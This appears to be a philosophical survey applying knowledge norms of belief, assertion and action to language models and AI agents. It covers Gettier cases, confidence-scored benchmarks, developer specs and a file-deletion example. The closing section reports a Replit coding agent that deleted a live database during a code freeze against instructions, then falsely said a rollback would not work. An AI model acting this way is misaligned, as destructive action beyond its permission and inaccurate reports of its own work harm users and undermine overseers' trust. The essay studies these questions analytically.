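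The wording of a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, and expressed each in 19 ways. They tested 18 fairly small models, and counted a model as persuaded only if it accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Appeals to an authority were especially persuasive, while "My brother believes" and "might be" were especially unpersuasive. Someone weighing evidence should respond this way, since a statement in a reference book is usually better evidence than a brother's belief. But models were also more easily persuaded when the claim was phrased as if for a child, which is no reason to believe it. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, were harder to persuade.

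### Conclusions drawn from false beliefs

Kantin and Comesaña (2010) argue in *Is Evidence Knowledge?* that if evidence were knowledge, there would be no Gettier cases. In one of Gettier's examples, a company president assures Smith that Jones will get a job, and Smith knows that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His conclusion is true and seems justified, but it isn't knowledge.

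Smith infers his conclusion from the false belief that Jones will get the job. On E=K, a false belief can't be evidence, so Smith's conclusion seems unjustified after all. One could reply that Smith's evidence is that the president told him Jones would get the job, which Smith does know. Kantin and Comesaña answer that defenders of E=K must show that the false belief plays no part in justifying the conclusion, not just that Smith knows something else that supports it.

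Borges (2016), in *E=K and The Gettier Problem*, also rejects the reply, because Smith reasoned from his belief about Jones and not from the president's words. Borges distinguishes having a warrant for a belief, which requires knowledge, from being reasonable in holding it. A belief is reasonable if it is probable enough, on the person's evidence, that they *know* the proposition. If a film crew has covered your street in foam, you have no warrant for believing that it has snowed, but your belief is reasonable because your evidence makes it very probable that you know it has. Smith's belief may likewise be reasonable even though he has no warrant for it.

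This preserves much of what people find plausible about Gettier's example, but the standard is high. Borges suggests a threshold somewhere between 0.95 and 0.99. With the false notice about the bridge, the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.947, and the probability that the model *knows* it is closed can't be higher, so it would not be reasonable for the model to believe the notice. If the chance of such a notice appearing when the bridge was open were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the probability that the bridge is closed would be 0.989, and the belief might be reasonable.

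### The evidence of deceived subjects

A more common objection concerns a person whose perception and memory have secretly been made unreliable by a demon. Many people think that this victim has the same evidence as we do. Kelly is willing to give up that claim, but insists that the victim's beliefs can still be rational and that her evidence must support them.

In 2000 Williamson replied that the victim knows how things *appear*, and that this knowledge supports her false beliefs. Kelly thinks this is Williamson's best reply but objects that people seldom form beliefs about appearances. When they see a red wall, they simply believe that there is one. If knowledge requires belief, they don't know that there appears to be a red wall, so on E=K they lack the evidence that Williamson attributes to them.

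Williamson now grants this for the sake of argument and says that the victim's beliefs lack evidence. Much like Miracchi, he thinks they seem reasonable because they come from good cognitive dispositions. Kelly objects that the demon, like a murderer who frames an innocent person, deceives rational people by giving them misleading evidence. But a detective deceived by the murderer knows that the suspect's fingerprints are on the weapon. The demon's victim may know nothing comparable, so the analogy assumes much of what Williamson denies.

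A model that reads a false notice is more like the detective, because the notice really is in its context. A model whose training text was full of invented addresses is closer to the demon's victim. It might answer "Rabat" when asked about the garden but retain no information about where that answer came from. Unless it knows something else that supports Rabat, it has no evidence for its answer, even if it processed the training text as well as any model could.

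Kelly's own solution is to count some other mental states, such as experiences, as evidence alongside knowledge. Kelly also suggests that a defender of E=K could deny that knowledge entails belief. Someone whose beliefs respond closely enough to how things appear could then know how they appear without beliefs about the appearances themselves. If the same holds for models, they could know what is in their context, and so have evidence, by responding to the text in the right way. But Kelly's deceived subject, like Jean, has many other beliefs.

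### Evidence gained by inference

In 2014 Jeffrey Dunn argued that E=K is inconsistent when we learn something by an inference that falls short of proof. Suppose you see white smoke from the Sistine Chapel, which should raise the probability that the cardinals have elected a pope to 0.9. If you come to know that they have, E=K makes this part of your evidence, so its probability must also be 1, which contradicts the 0.9.

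Williamson, in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, replies that the two figures belong to different times. The bridge example has the same stages:

| Stage | Probability that the bridge is closed |
|---|---|
| Before the model reads the notice | 0.5 |
| When it knows only that the notice says so | 0.95 |
| When it has concluded, and knows, that the bridge is closed | 1 |

Dunn had considered a similar answer and found the last rise mysterious, because no new outside information explains it. Williamson replies that new knowledge need not come from outside. You might see a woman who looks familiar and realise only minutes later that she was John's sister. In the smoke case, you also need favourable circumstances to gain knowledge. If a disgruntled Swiss Guard had lit the fire before the vote was over, you would have drawn the same conclusion without gaining knowledge, and the probability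 would have stayed at 0.9.

This answers the charge of inconsistency. It also means a model can gain evidence while it reasons, even without new text from outside. But if the notice is false, the model never reaches the last stage, however firmly it writes that the bridge is closed. If it then treats the closure as certain when planning a detour, it is relying on something that isn't part of its evidence.

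## Knowledge as the standard for what an AI system asserts

A model that has read only the mistaken notice may tell the driver flatly, "The bridge is closed", and she takes a long detour for nothing. The model had good evidence, but on Williamson's view there was still something wrong with its answer. He thinks that assertion, the act of stating that something is so, has a rule of its own, the knowledge norm of assertion:

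One must assert p only if one knows that p.

Williamson holds that this rule makes assertion what it is, as the rules of chess make chess what it is. The rule isn't a moral one, so someone who lies to protect a friend may do the right thing and still break it. In the same way, a chess player under threat of torture has an excellent reason to move a rook diagonally, but the move is still illegal. The rule also doesn't require anyone to assert everything they know, so a model with hidden knowledge doesn't break it by failing to give the answers it stores.

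### What the norm explains

According to *No Norm of Assertion*, Williamson supposes that assertion has a rule and considers what that would explain. He points to three features of ordinary conversation.

If a guide says that the garden closes at six, a visitor can fairly ask, "How do you know?" "I never claimed to know" would be a poor reply, even though the guide said nothing about what she knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* adds that "Do you know that?" is a more aggressive challenge, and "You don't know that!" more aggressive still. This makes sense if knowledge gives a speaker the authority to assert. The visitor first asks the guide to show her authority, then questions whether she has it, then denies it. The knowledge norm also explains why "I don't know" is a good answer to "When does the garden close?", even though the question is about the garden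 and not about the guide.

A critic could reply that "How do you know?" only asks for reasons. Once the guide has given good ones, few visitors would say, "Those are excellent reasons, but how do you *know*?"

The next feature is an odd kind of sentence that G. E. Moore noticed. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" could easily be true, but it sounds absurd. The norm explains this as follows:

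1. To assert the whole sentence properly, a speaker must know the whole of it.
2. Whoever knows the whole of it knows that dogs bark.
3. But if the speaker knows that dogs bark, the second half of the sentence is false.
4. Nobody can know a falsehood, so nobody can properly assert the sentence.

"Dogs bark, but I don't *believe* that they do" sounds just as absurd. The same explanation works only if knowing something entails believing it, which is the entailment thesis. Anyone who rejects that thesis, as Radford did, needs another explanation, perhaps that sincere speakers express their beliefs.

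Finally, suppose a friend has one of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. You tell her, "Your ticket lost", and she throws it away. If she finds out you were relying only on the odds, she can fairly complain, even if the ticket did lose. According to the norm, you did wrong because you didn't know it had lost. Yet the probability that it had lost was 0.999, which is probably higher than for many things people properly assert from memory. Williamson mentions that courts similarly hesitate to admit strong but merely statistical evidence that a particular person did something wrong.

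### Weaker norms

Other philosophers think that speakers need less than knowledge. Matthew Weiner requires only that the assertion be true, and Kent Bach that the speaker believe it. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey require that it be credible or reasonable to believe. The norms give different verdicts on three sincere statements:

| Statement | Truth | Belief | Reasonable belief | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
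| "The bridge is closed", from a reliable source that is wrong this time | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| "The bridge is closed", from a hunch that happens to be right | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| "Your ticket lost", from the odds alone, when it did lose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

Defenders of the weaker norms have to explain the lottery case another way. Weiner appeals to general principles of conversation. For instance, a flat "Your ticket lost" might suggest that the speaker has heard the result. His evidence against the knowledge norm comes from predictions. A fan can say "We'll win on Saturday" without knowing it, and hardly anyone will object.

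Many critics also think the knowledge norm is too harsh on honest mistakes. Its defenders answer that someone can break a rule and have a good excuse. Williamson compares promises, since people can't always tell whether they have kept one. Someone who promised to water a neighbour's roses but carefully watered the wrong bed has broken her promise, though nobody should blame her. This is a reasonable way to understand the false notice, but critics rightly point out that a defender of almost any rule could explain away counterexamples by saying that the speaker broke it blamelessly.

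### What people say about false assertions

Philosophers have also tested whether ordinary speakers follow the knowledge norm. In *The test of truth*, Turri described Maria, a watch collector who keeps a very accurate inventory. When a guest asks whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner, she checks the inventory, which lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right and others that it was wrong, and all said whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. Across six studies, nearly everyone approved of well-supported assertions when they were true, and most people rejected them when they were false. These results favour a norm that requires truth, but they don't favour the knowledge norm over the truth norm, because Turri deliberately ignored the difference between the two.

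Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, found the opposite with a similar question. Bob has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. Most participants answered that Bob should say she drives an American car (80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese).

In a second story, Carlos tells a woman at an airport that her flight leaves from gate 24. 96–99% of participants approved when he had read this on the departure list, but only 2–12% did when he had just a hunch. In both versions, most participants thought that Carlos believed what he said, so the result is strong evidence against the belief norm. Kneer concludes that speakers need justified belief, and Reuter and Brössel (2019) reach the same conclusion in *No knowledge required*.

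Turri had already criticised an earlier study in which Kneer used the story about Bob. In that study, people chose between "yes" and "no" when asked what Bob should say, but between "really knows" and "merely believes" when asked what he knew. Turri, in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, gave 201 Americans matching options for both questions. These are the results when Jill no longer drove an American car:

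| Options | Bob should say it | Bob knows it |
|---|---|---|
| "Should" or "should not"; "knows" or "doesn't know" | 93% | 60% |
| "Actually should" or "only thinks he should"; "actually knows" or "only thinks he knows" | 22% | 2% |

Bob can't know something false, so the 60% figure suggests that many people given the plain options were describing how things seemed to Bob. Kneer's 2021 study also used plain options, so its figures may be high partly for the same reason.

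But the contrasting options also have a problem, because "only thinks he should" invites people to judge Bob by facts he doesn't have. A doctor who gives a patient the standard drug, unaware of an undetectable allergy, did what she should have done based on what she knew, but not based on all the facts. With both sets of options, more people approved of Bob's statement than said he knew it was true. Turri also allows exceptions to the knowledge norm and claims only that people strongly tend to follow it, a weaker view than Williamson's. The experiments give good evidence that sincerity is not enough, but they don't settle whether a well-supported falsehood breaks the rules.

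### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known objection to the knowledge norm concerns Stella, a devoutly religious schoolteacher who believes in creationism. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks it is her duty to teach what the evidence supports. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from more ape-like ancestors. Lackey argues as follows:

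1. Stella's assertion is proper.
2. She doesn't believe what she asserts.
3. Whoever knows something believes it.
4. So she doesn't know what she asserts, and the knowledge norm is false.

Step 3 is the entailment thesis. Anyone who rejects it can say that Stella knows that humans evolved even though she doesn't believe it, so her lesson is no counterexample. Her case is then like that of Karen, the student who rejected her physics course. But if Stella's knowledge is enough, she could apparently tell the class, "Humans evolved, but I don't believe it", without breaking the norm, which is the problem that Moore's sentence already suggested. Lackey's norm has the same problem, because it doesn't require belief either.

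Another response keeps the entailment thesis but relaxes the norm, so that a speaker need only be *in a position to know*. Stella meets this standard because she has all the evidence she needs and lacks only the belief. The lottery player's friend does not meet it, since even a firm belief based on the odds would not be knowledge. This compromise seems attractive, though it gives up the claim that speakers must actually know what they assert.

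In *Selfless Assertions*, Turri argues against step 2 instead. He gave Stella's story to 150 people, leaving out Lackey's statement that Stella neither believes nor knows what she says. He then asked whether "at least on some level" she believes, knows or recognises that humans evolved. 81% agreed, with little difference between the three verbs, and 87% said that she should tell her students.

The phrase "at least on some level" probably raised the first figure. When Turri left it out for a similar story about a doctor, agreement fell from 89% to 73%, still a clear majority. A bigger problem is that participants who thought it more immoral to withhold evolution from schoolchildren also agreed more strongly that Stella should teach it. Many may have been judging what a good teacher does rather than what the rules of assertion allow. Lackey can also insist that her Stella has no such belief,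 even if readers naturally suppose that she does.

A language model without convictions would resemble Stella in that it could pass on well-supported information without believing it. But Lackey's norm, as *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* summarises it, requires both that it be reasonable to believe the claim and that the speaker assert it *for this reason*. Stella meets the second condition, but a model that gives the same answer only because training rewarded it would not.

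### Whether a model asserts anything

These norms apply only to assertions, so a talking clock that announces the wrong time breaks none of them, because it doesn't assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to think that chatbots differ from the clock. First, developers tune chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Second, chatbots seem to distinguish stating something from asking, joking or telling a story, and we worry about a false statement in an answer but not in a short story. Third, chatbots behave much as asserters do, defending and explaining what they have said and withdrawing it when someone shows that it is wrong.

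On the other side, many theories require an asserter to understand the words, to be capable of belief and intention, or to keep track of what the listener thinks. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, add the social condition that other people must be able to sanction the speaker. Williams and Bayne report Butlin and Viebahn's example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to its loss of credibility, but the loss isn't bad *for it*, so nobody has sanctioned it. Butlin and Viebahn think tuned chatbots can't be sanctioned either, because they have no interests.

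Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from how people pass on knowledge. A cooperative speaker considers the listener's goal and tries to get things right for her, which Almotahari considers a kind of respect. Anyone who shows us that respect deserves it in return. Almotahari argues that we don't owe language models this respect, so they can't be showing it to us, and that they can't assert without it. The weak point is the claim that we owe models no respect in return. A chatbot that adjusts its answer to a traveller's goal seems to meet much of the description of respect. This could lead someone to conclude either that we do owe it respect or that this kind of respect doesn't always have to be returned.

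Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suspect that existing theories of assertion are too tied to human speakers. Williams and Bayne answer that nobody has yet produced a broader theory and shown it to be better, and they prefer to compare chatbots with toddlers. A child who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has only some of an asserter's abilities, and has those only partly, so they call her a "proto-asserter". The comparison fits the mixed evidence about chatbots well, but it leaves open how far the norm applies to them, because we correct toddlers who call a rhinoceros a dinosaur but don't accuse them of speaking without authority.

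Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that users play a game of make-believe in which a chatbot's outputs have meaning, and that they can still learn about the world from the game. If so, a misled driver is really harmed even if no one asserted anything.

### Whether the norm could bind developers

Perhaps the developer is making the assertion. Philip Nickel's model is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks the words, but he is responsible for the request. This model fits some machines, such as the AI system in Mitchell Green and Jan Michel's example, which issues traffic fines for a police department that takes responsibility for all of them. A general chatbot usually has nobody in the father's role, because nobody at the company has considered the sentence that the driver reads.

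If a company did endorse every output in advance, it would constantly break the knowledge norm. Some outputs are false, and the company couldn't know that millions of others were true because it had never examined them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* rejects shifting responsibility to the owners for a different reason, arguing that people can't make sense of their conversations with chatbots without holding the chatbots themselves responsible.

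The knowledge norm applies to developers' own assertions. A company that advertises its model as reliable on medical questions should know that it is. Its duty to make the model reliable arises instead because people will act on the model's outputs. For the same reason, a manufacturer shouldn't sell a thermometer that displays random numbers, even though thermometers assert nothing. A developer could still adopt the knowledge norm as a design standard, whether or not the system's outputs are assertions, and build the system to give unqualified answers only where users could gain knowledge from them.

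### Scoring answers by confidence

Engineers must be able to train and test for a design standard. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests encourage bluffing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

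They propose stating a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the target. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model with a 0.7 chance of being right then scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average and should abstain, while one with a 0.9 chance scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer.

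| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (costs 1) | t = 0.75 (costs 3) | t = 0.9 (costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.99 |

Testers can vary the target and check whether the model's errors fall as the penalty rises. They don't need to measure the model's confidence, which is hard to do.

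*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method that changes the training instead. The model states its confidence along with its answer, and the reward combines a point for correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Suppose a model answers 70% of some type of question correctly. If it always states 0.7, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it always states 1, the average penalty is 0.3. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the true rate, so the training rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately.

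### Why no target reproduces the knowledge norm

Suppose the friend with the lottery ticket asks a chatbot whether the ticket lost. The chance that it did is 0.999, so with a target of 0.75 the chatbot should say flatly that it lost, but the knowledge norm forbids that answer.

Raising the target doesn't help. In a lottery with n tickets and one winner, the chance that a given ticket lost is 1 − 1/n, which exceeds the target t whenever n is greater than 1/(1 − t). Even a target of 0.9999 permits the model to say flatly that the ticket lost once there are more than 10,000 tickets. Any target below 1 has this problem, and a target of 1 would prevent the model from asserting almost anything.

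The difference matters in practice. If all 1,000 ticket holders ask the chatbot and it tells each of them that they lost, it earns 999 − 3 = 996 points with a target of 0.75, and the winner throws away the prize. "Your ticket almost certainly lost, but check the result" would have served everyone better, and the chatbot could know that this was true. Kalai and colleagues accept that scoring only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" leaves out such hedged replies.

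The rules also give different results when no lottery is involved. The model that read the false notice about the bridge had a 0.95 chance of being right, so the target of 0.75 permitted its answer, but the knowledge norm didn't, because the model didn't know that the bridge was closed. If Kate knew the date when she panicked in her exam, the knowledge norm permitted her to give it, but she would have left the answer blank under a rule based on how confident she felt.

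A confidence scale can also be too coarse to pick out the lottery case. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model sees its own earlier answer and chooses one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The top label covers probabilities from 0.9 to 1, so the claim that a lottery ticket lost would get the same label as a fairly good guess. A finer scale would separate the two by probability, but the lottery claim differs from knowledge in the kind of support it has. A newspaper report of the winning number can let someone know that a ticket lost, even if newspapers misprint the number more than one time in a thousand.

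Confidence targets are probably the better tool for most questions, since a grader can check whether an answer is right much more easily than whether the model knew it. The knowledge norm is most useful as a correction to those targets when a system has only general odds to go on and the user may take an unqualified answer as information about the particular case.

### What developers ask for and what models do

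Developers' published rules mostly combine belief with calibration, which means matching confidence to the evidence. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, requires Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and to convey no more or less confidence than it has. These requirements don't apply to persuasive essays or role-play that a user has requested. If Claude has no beliefs, the belief requirement, taken literally, would rule out every sincere assertion, so in practice it must refer to something like what the model represents as true.

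The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives a rough ranking of outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking fits Kalai and colleagues' scoring well, but it puts a confident lucky guess at the top, and asserting a lucky guess violates the knowledge norm. Neither company makes knowledge the condition for an unhedged statement.

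Models often fall short even of the weaker standards, as when they repeated the false answers in Jeripity Venkata's prompts. In May 2026, Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie of Cornell University reported how ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled ambiguous questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, the models often recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but when left to respond normally, they hardly ever asked the user what she meant. The Claude models asked most often, about 5% of the time, and most of the others were near zero.

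These models were old by 2026, and ambiguity is different from ignorance of a fact. But a model that can't tell which of two gardens a visitor means doesn't know that the one she wants closes at six, however much it knows about both. The models could often detect the ambiguity when asked, so they failed mainly by not asking a clarifying question. Tests that give no credit for such questions do nothing to correct this.

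## Knowledge as the standard for what an AI agent acts on

If a chatbot wrongly tells a driver that a bridge is closed, she still decides whether to take the detour. An AI agent may make such decisions itself. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent finds a large folder of old project files. Deleting the folder is harmless if a backup exists elsewhere, but would otherwise do serious harm.

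In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), Hawthorne and Stanley proposed the knowledge norm of practical reasoning. It applies when a choice depends on a proposition p, meaning that the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. Under this norm, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting in such a choice if and only if you know that p.

The rule consists of two claims, and critics have attacked both. The necessity claim is that you may rely on p only if you know it. The sufficiency claim is that knowing p is enough to permit relying on it.

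### Acting on something one does not know

Hawthorne and Stanley start from the way people criticise each other. A chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. If the assistant takes it out without knowing whether it is done, he has done his job badly, even if the cake is perfect. People often give AI agents instructions like this, such as "Delete the folder if there is a backup". An agent that deletes the folder without finding out whether there is a backup has followed the instruction badly, even if one exists.

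The norm concerns reasons, so someone can break it and still do the right thing. If a stranger offers you $5 for a lottery ticket with an expected return of $2, you should sell it. But "this ticket will lose" is a bad reason for selling, because you don't know that it will.

People often have to act without knowing. A driver who thinks a restaurant is probably to the left, and has no way to find out, should turn left. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that she can act on something she does know, such as that three of the five people she asked pointed left. But a premise about evidence or probability supports less than the claim itself would. Someone who knows only that rain is likely might take an umbrella on a walk, while someone who knows that it will rain might stay at home. An AI agent that knows only that there is probably a backup has a poor reason to delete files that nobody can replace.

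Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, describes a harder case for the knowledge norm. A woman checks the train timetable online and leaves her office at noon to catch the 12.20 express. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, but by luck the old one also lists a 12.20 express. Her belief about the train is justified and true but isn't knowledge, yet it still seems appropriate for her to rely on it. Hawthorne and Stanley would say that she broke the norm but had a good excuse. Brown answers that the woman doesn't seem to have done anything that needs excusing.

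In another of Brown's cases, a man would be at fault for *not* relying on such a belief. He finds a shopping list with potatoes on it. His children wrote it as a game, but the family really has run out. If he comes home with beer and no potatoes, he can hardly defend himself by saying that he didn't know they were needed. Hawthorne and Stanley could reply that he knew there was a list with potatoes on it, which was reason enough to buy some. That reply works less well for the train, because the woman reasoned from the claim that there was a 12.20 express, and it is hard to see why she shouldn't have. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, also argues that people may treat something as a reason without knowing it.

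Hawthorne and Stanley's best case for requiring more than justified belief is about Hannah, whose husband goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably assumes he is dead, and she remarries. When he returns, he can fairly complain that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing he was dead. But her belief was also false, so a rule that required only true belief would explain his complaint equally well.

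### Knowing something and checking anyway

In Brown's best-known example, a surgeon examined a patient in the morning and knows that the left kidney is diseased. That afternoon, with the patient on the operating table, she stops to read the notes. A student asks whether she doesn't even know which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, because of how bad it would be to remove the wrong one. If the nurse is right, knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it.

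Bets raise the same problem. Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to bet her home on it to win £1.

Weatherson accepts that the surgeon knows which kidney to remove. Checking the notes is a good rule for surgeons because it catches lapses of memory, and a surgeon should follow the rule even when her memory is right. Weatherson adds that if the danger of a mistake were the whole reason for checking, it would be hard to say why one check is enough. A surgeon reading the notes for the seventeenth time couldn't defend herself by pointing out how bad it would be to remove the wrong kidney. Critics can answer that each further check removes less risk while the delay does just as much harm.

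Hawthorne and Stanley suggest judging someone's reasoning separately from the character it reveals. On this view, someone who accepts Liz's bet may reason correctly this time, but shows a tendency that would lead to disaster in similar cases where they only seem to know. Brown objects that if Liz really knows where she was born, the cases in which she would be wrong must be remote, so the tendency will rarely do harm. People accept a small risk of disaster whenever they cross a road that looks clear.

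Brown's objection is a good one for a single person, but weaker for software that runs in many copies. Suppose that deleting without checking goes wrong once in 100,000 times. If copies of an agent make a million deletions a day, about ten deletions will go wrong every day.

### Whether high stakes remove knowledge

One could also defend the sufficiency claim by saying that the surgeon no longer knows which kidney is diseased, because a mistake would be so serious. Fantl and McGrath defend this kind of view in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know* (2014), using a story adapted from William Clifford. A museum visitor reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy. Nothing depends on it for her, and she can know it from the placard. A shipowner with the same evidence would not be justified in sending a ship full of emigrants to sea. Fantl and McGrath conclude that he doesn't know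 the ship is seaworthy, even if it is.

They reach this conclusion in four steps:

1. If the shipowner knows that the ship is seaworthy, this gives him a reason to believe some other things, such as that it would return safely from a short voyage.
2. It then also gives him a reason to believe that an inspection would waste money.
3. If so, it gives him a reason to send the ship out without an inspection.
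4. If it is a reason for doing so, the chance that the ship is not seaworthy can't prevent it from justifying the action.

Since he isn't justified in sending the ship out uninspected, he doesn't know that it is seaworthy. The last step is the most disputable. Fantl and McGrath support it by pointing out that it would be absurd to weigh the fact that the ship is seaworthy against the serious risk that it isn't. But people do say things like "It's seaworthy, but I'd better have it inspected, just in case". Fantl and McGrath think such speakers are wavering. That explanation doesn't fit Brown's nurse, who is talking about someone else and doesn't seem to be wavering.

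Stanley argued in 2005 that knowledge depends on what is at stake. Weatherson agrees that it depends on a person's situation, but thinks the possible loss matters only in comparison with the possible gain. In one of his examples, Darja has read the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination in a reliable book. A quiz offers her $50 for the right date and lets her look it up first. She should look it up, since this takes almost no effort. Weatherson concludes that she doesn't know the date while she is playing, although she can't lose more than the $50 prize.

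That is hard to accept, and Weatherson doesn't claim it is intuitive. He argues that answering straight away would be a bad risk, and that relying on what you know isn't. Ordinary speakers may not share this view of knowledge. *Are Folks Purists or Pragmatic Encroachers?* reports three experiments in which people's judgements about whether someone knew something did not vary with the stakes.

If stakes do matter, we have to ask whose stakes count. The agent loses nothing if the company's files disappear, so if only its own losses counted, it could very easily know that there was a backup. Weatherson considers a similar case, in which a person takes a risk that would harm only people he doesn't care about. Weatherson holds that this person still lacks knowledge, because he *ought* to check even if he doesn't care. This seems right for an agent that acts on other people's behalf.

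Weatherson also thinks that a person knows something only if they can rely on it in every inquiry they are pursuing. On this view, a historian who spends her free time investigating whether the Battle of Hastings really took place in 1066 doesn't know the date at work either. Similarly, if a language model were a single knower, one user's risky task could make the model lose knowledge it was using for thousands of other users. Treating each session as a separate agent is more plausible for this purpose.

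### Deleting files that may have a backup

Suppose that deleting the folder is worth 1 if there is a backup and −1,000 if there isn't, and that the agent is 0.98 confident that there is one. The expected value of deleting it is:

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −19.02

The agent could instead check first, at a cost of 0.1, and delete the folder only if the backup is there. If the check is reliable, the expected value is:

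0.98 × (1 − 0.1) + 0.02 × (−0.1) = 0.88

Leaving the folder alone is worth 0, so checking is best. It remains best at much higher levels of confidence:

| Confidence that there is a backup | Delete now | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −19.02 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.899 |
| 0.9999 | 0.8999 | 0.8999 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Skipping the check saves 0.1 if there is a backup and loses an extra 999.9 if there isn't, so it is worthwhile only if the odds of a backup are better than 9,999 to 1.

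Now suppose that there is in fact a backup, that the agent's confidence comes from a log recording a successful backup last week, and that systems like this can know things. The theories have different implications for whether the agent knows about the backup:

| View | Does the agent know that there is a backup? | Why it should check |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | Possibly, if the log is good enough evidence | Knowledge isn't always enough for acting |
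| Fantl and McGrath | No | The log is too weak to justify this deletion |
| Weatherson | No | The odds are 49 to 1, far below 9,999 to 1 |
| Hawthorne and Stanley | No, if 0.98 is the probability on its evidence | It knows only that a backup is likely |
| Expected value alone | The question doesn't matter | Checking has the highest expected value |

On Fantl and McGrath's view, another agent with the same log might know that there was a backup if it only had to mention the backup in a routine report. Weatherson's answer would stay the same if we divided all the gains and losses by 1,000, because the odds would not change.

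Hawthorne and Stanley's answer depends on what the 0.98 measures. They think that whatever you know has a probability of 1 on your evidence. If the agent knows that there is a backup, and the 0.98 reflects only a lack of confidence, they would allow it to delete the folder. They discuss someone who knows that they turned off the coffee pot but feels anxious after leaving home. They have some sympathy for the view that this person shouldn't go back to check, though doing so would be excusable. This is sensible for coffee pots but risky for an agent, because its lack of confidence may be the only warning that something is wrong.

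Checking is the right choice on all the views, and the calculation gives that result without using the concept of knowledge. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that knowledge can't be the norm of action, because we often don't know which choice will turn out best. All we can reasonably do is choose an option with a good chance of success and a fairly small downside. This view is attractive because it explains the surgeon, Liz's bet and the seventeenth check in the same way.

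But someone has to decide which possibilities to include in the calculation. The one above leaves out the possibilities that the backup is damaged or is on the same disk that the agent is about to clear. Weatherson proposes that we may leave out any possibility we know to be false, and illustrates this with two ice-cream trucks. Each has to choose one of five spots along a beach, with two customers at each spot, and everyone buys from the nearest truck. Parking at either end always sells fewer ice creams than parking one spot further in. An owner who knows that her rival is sensible can therefore ignore the possibility that he will park at an end, and the middle is then her best spot wherever he parks. If she couldn't ignore it, the middle would not always be best, because with her rival at the first spot she would sell 8 ice creams from the second spot but only 7 from the middle.

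The example shows how people use knowledge to simplify a decision, but it doesn't show that they need knowledge to make it. The middle spot has a higher expected value than the second as long as the rival is less than 50% likely to park at the first, so the owner only has to think that the rival probably won't park there.

A bigger problem for the expected-value view is that it needs a precise figure for the agent's confidence. The agent should delete without checking only if that figure is above 0.9999, and nobody can measure a language model's confidence so precisely. An instruction to find out whether there is a backup doesn't require a precise figure. Small chances of error also add up over a long task. If an agent relies on twenty independent assumptions that are each 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 67%.

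### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, it reportedly did this during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work.

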